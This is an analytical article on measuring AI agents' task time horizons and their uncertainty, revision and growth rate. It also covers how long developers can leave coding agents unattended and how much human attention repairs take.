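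The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November relies mostly on estimates of how long its tasks take people. Newsroom America reports that the suite adds tasks far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, such as designing new evaluations, on which the models did poorly. According to Faisal, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks about a work week long.

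Faisal gives no confidence interval for the 40-hour work week. METR's usual uncertainty, a factor of two in each direction, would give a range of 20 to 80 hours. That range doesn't account for errors in the task lengths.

If those errors are random, they affect the doubling time much less than the horizon, because METR's tasks range from about a second to many hours. A consistent error in the lengths of the longest tasks would matter more. Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham was concerned that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most long tasks had no human completion times. If the short tasks' lengths were right but every task of around 40 hours really took 20, the doubling time from o3 in April 2025 to the November result would be 5.2 months instead of 4.1.

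But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the recent pace, because the best models had passed it by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes.

The unit may also change. Cotra doubts that the time one person needs still measures a task's difficulty once the task takes several weeks, because people would normally divide the work. Cunningham has proposed using the calendar time that a large team would take instead. A project of six person-months might take such a team six weeks, so horizons measured in team time couldn't be compared directly with METR's old figures.

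### Delays, gaps and corrections

Testing a new model takes METR at least one or two weeks. At the current pace, the longest horizon grows by 4 to 9% in that time, which is far less than the uncertainty in any one measurement.

The error is larger when METR skips a model. METR warns that its results don't cover all of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of the risks of autonomous AI. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 each lacked a published horizon at some point in 2026. If METR skips a model and tests the company's next one four months later, the company's latest published horizon may by then be less than half of what it should be.

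A correction can also make a figure obsolete. On 3 March, 11 days after first publishing Opus 4.6's horizon, METR removed the accidental penalty on steep slopes and cut the figure from about 14 hours 30 minutes to 12 hours. METR says the penalty had tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones.

The correction lowered the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by 17%, about as much as the longest horizon grows in a month. Someone who copied the estimate in late February and adjusted it upward for later progress would still be starting from a number that was too high.

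### Whether the pace will hold

*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because AI companies couldn't keep rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning once it made up a large share of their total computing power. The 3.6-month figure shows no slowdown so far, although a trend fitted to models released over many months could hide a recent one.

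Other data seemed to show a sudden acceleration. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. If the growth of time horizons had sped up as much, the estimate of 3.6 months would already be out of date.

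AI capabilities probably did not change pace at that point. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index of AI ability shows such a change. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and these capability measures: models also differ in how well they use a long output to work towards an answer, and getting better at this can raise test results without much change in the loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved models while barely changing their loss.

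Nobody knows how the trend will continue over several years. Kwa finds it plausible that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on task length. But he writes in his note for METR that different assumptions about this can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050 in one well-known forecasting model.

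### Whether neglect time ages at the same rate

Suppose the developer measured a neglect time of 70 minutes in May, and by November the best models' time horizons have tripled. There's no good reason to expect the neglect time to have tripled too, to three and a half hours.

Agents are also getting faster. A 12-hour horizon at five times human speed corresponds to 2 hours 24 minutes of running time. If a new agent has a 24-hour horizon but works at ten times human speed, its running time is still 2 hours 24 minutes. The developer gets twice as much work done in that time but can't leave the agent unattended for any longer.

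The scaffold can change independently of the model. If an update lets the agent edit files without approval, its neglect time could go from a few minutes to an hour with the same model. Improvements can also shorten neglect time. Blahunka's agents more than halved the time their screen tests took, and an agent that spends less time waiting for tests reaches its next mistake sooner, just as a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner.

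The interface matters because an agent's question stops the work only until the developer notices it. If the agent starts sending its questions to the developer's phone, time away from the desk during the day delays the work less. Phone notifications make no difference at night unless the developer is willing to be woken up.

A new model immediately changes how long an agent can work alone, but users revise their estimate of that time only with experience. This may be one reason Claude Code's longest turns lengthened only gradually. If a developer still checks every hour out of habit, the usage data will show hour-long absences even if the agent could now work alone for four hours.

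The work people delegate may change the most. If the developer used the old agent for small features and gives the new one whole database moves, the time until the first problem could shrink even though the agent is better. OpenAI's internal records suggest that the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at very different rates. The 50% horizon implied by its success rates without intervention rose from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The implied 80% horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes, a rate at which doubling would take almost two years. These rates are rough, but Naam also found slow growth at 80%.

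### Rarer failures that take longer to fix

Even if neglect time did grow as fast as the time horizon, the human work needed might not fall in proportion, because Kwa argues that the remaining failures will probably take longer to fix. An agent that keeps running a command with a misspelt file name needs one line of help, but if an agent has copied thousands of orders with the wrong time zone, somebody has to find the cause, work out which orders it affected and check the repair.

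Suppose a large job used to need eight interventions of ten minutes each, or 80 minutes of the developer's attention. With an agent that has twice the horizon, the same job needs only four interventions.

| Time per intervention | Total attention | Change from 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Half as much |
| 15 minutes | 60 minutes | A quarter less |
| 20 minutes | 80 minutes | None |
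| 25 minutes | 100 minutes | A quarter more |

More generally, suppose the horizon grows by a factor g, the number of interventions falls by the same factor, and each one takes g^a times as long. The total attention then falls by a factor of

g^(1 − a)

If a is 0, repairs take as long as before, and a horizon ten times longer cuts the attention needed to a tenth. If a is 0.5, the attention needed falls to a little under a third. If a is 1, the developer saves nothing. Kwa's argument is a reason to expect less automation than the horizon suggests, but he doesn't estimate how fast repairs get longer, so we can't tell from it how much less.

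### What a dated estimate should state

A developer can use an old published time horizon only if they know the model, the scaffold, the type of tasks, the success threshold, the confidence interval and the date. They also need to know the versions of the test suite and the analysis, since METR has changed both. For example, "twelve hours" for Opus 4.6 should at least come with "50% success, software and research tasks, January 2026 suite, corrected 3 March 2026, interval 5.3 to 66 hours".

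A neglect time needs more detail because it depends on the user's own setup. A useful entry might read: "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, file edits and tests allowed without approval, small features in the web application, 50% chance of trouble by 70 minutes, eight runs, May 2026". Readers can see from the number of runs how little evidence there is, and from the permissions why the figure might not apply after an update.

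The developer should look up published horizons again when the old ones are likely to be wrong by more than they can accept. If an error of a factor k is acceptable, the time between checks is

D × log₂ k

With a 3.6-month doubling time, the best available horizon grows by half in 2.1 months. Checking more often than every three or four months adds little, because a single measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, about as much as the horizon grows in that time.

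A change in the setup is a better sign than elapsed time that the developer's own estimate of neglect time is out of date. The developer should start a new record whenever they switch models, update the scaffold, change the agent's permissions or begin delegating a different kind of job.

Building a new record can take hours instead of months. The developer's eight runs averaged one problem per 163 minutes. If a new agent does similar jobs for about eight hours in total without a problem, and its risk is constant, the developer can be 95% confident that it has problems no more often than that. One or two problems in those eight hours would prove little, because an agent no better than the old one would have about three on average.
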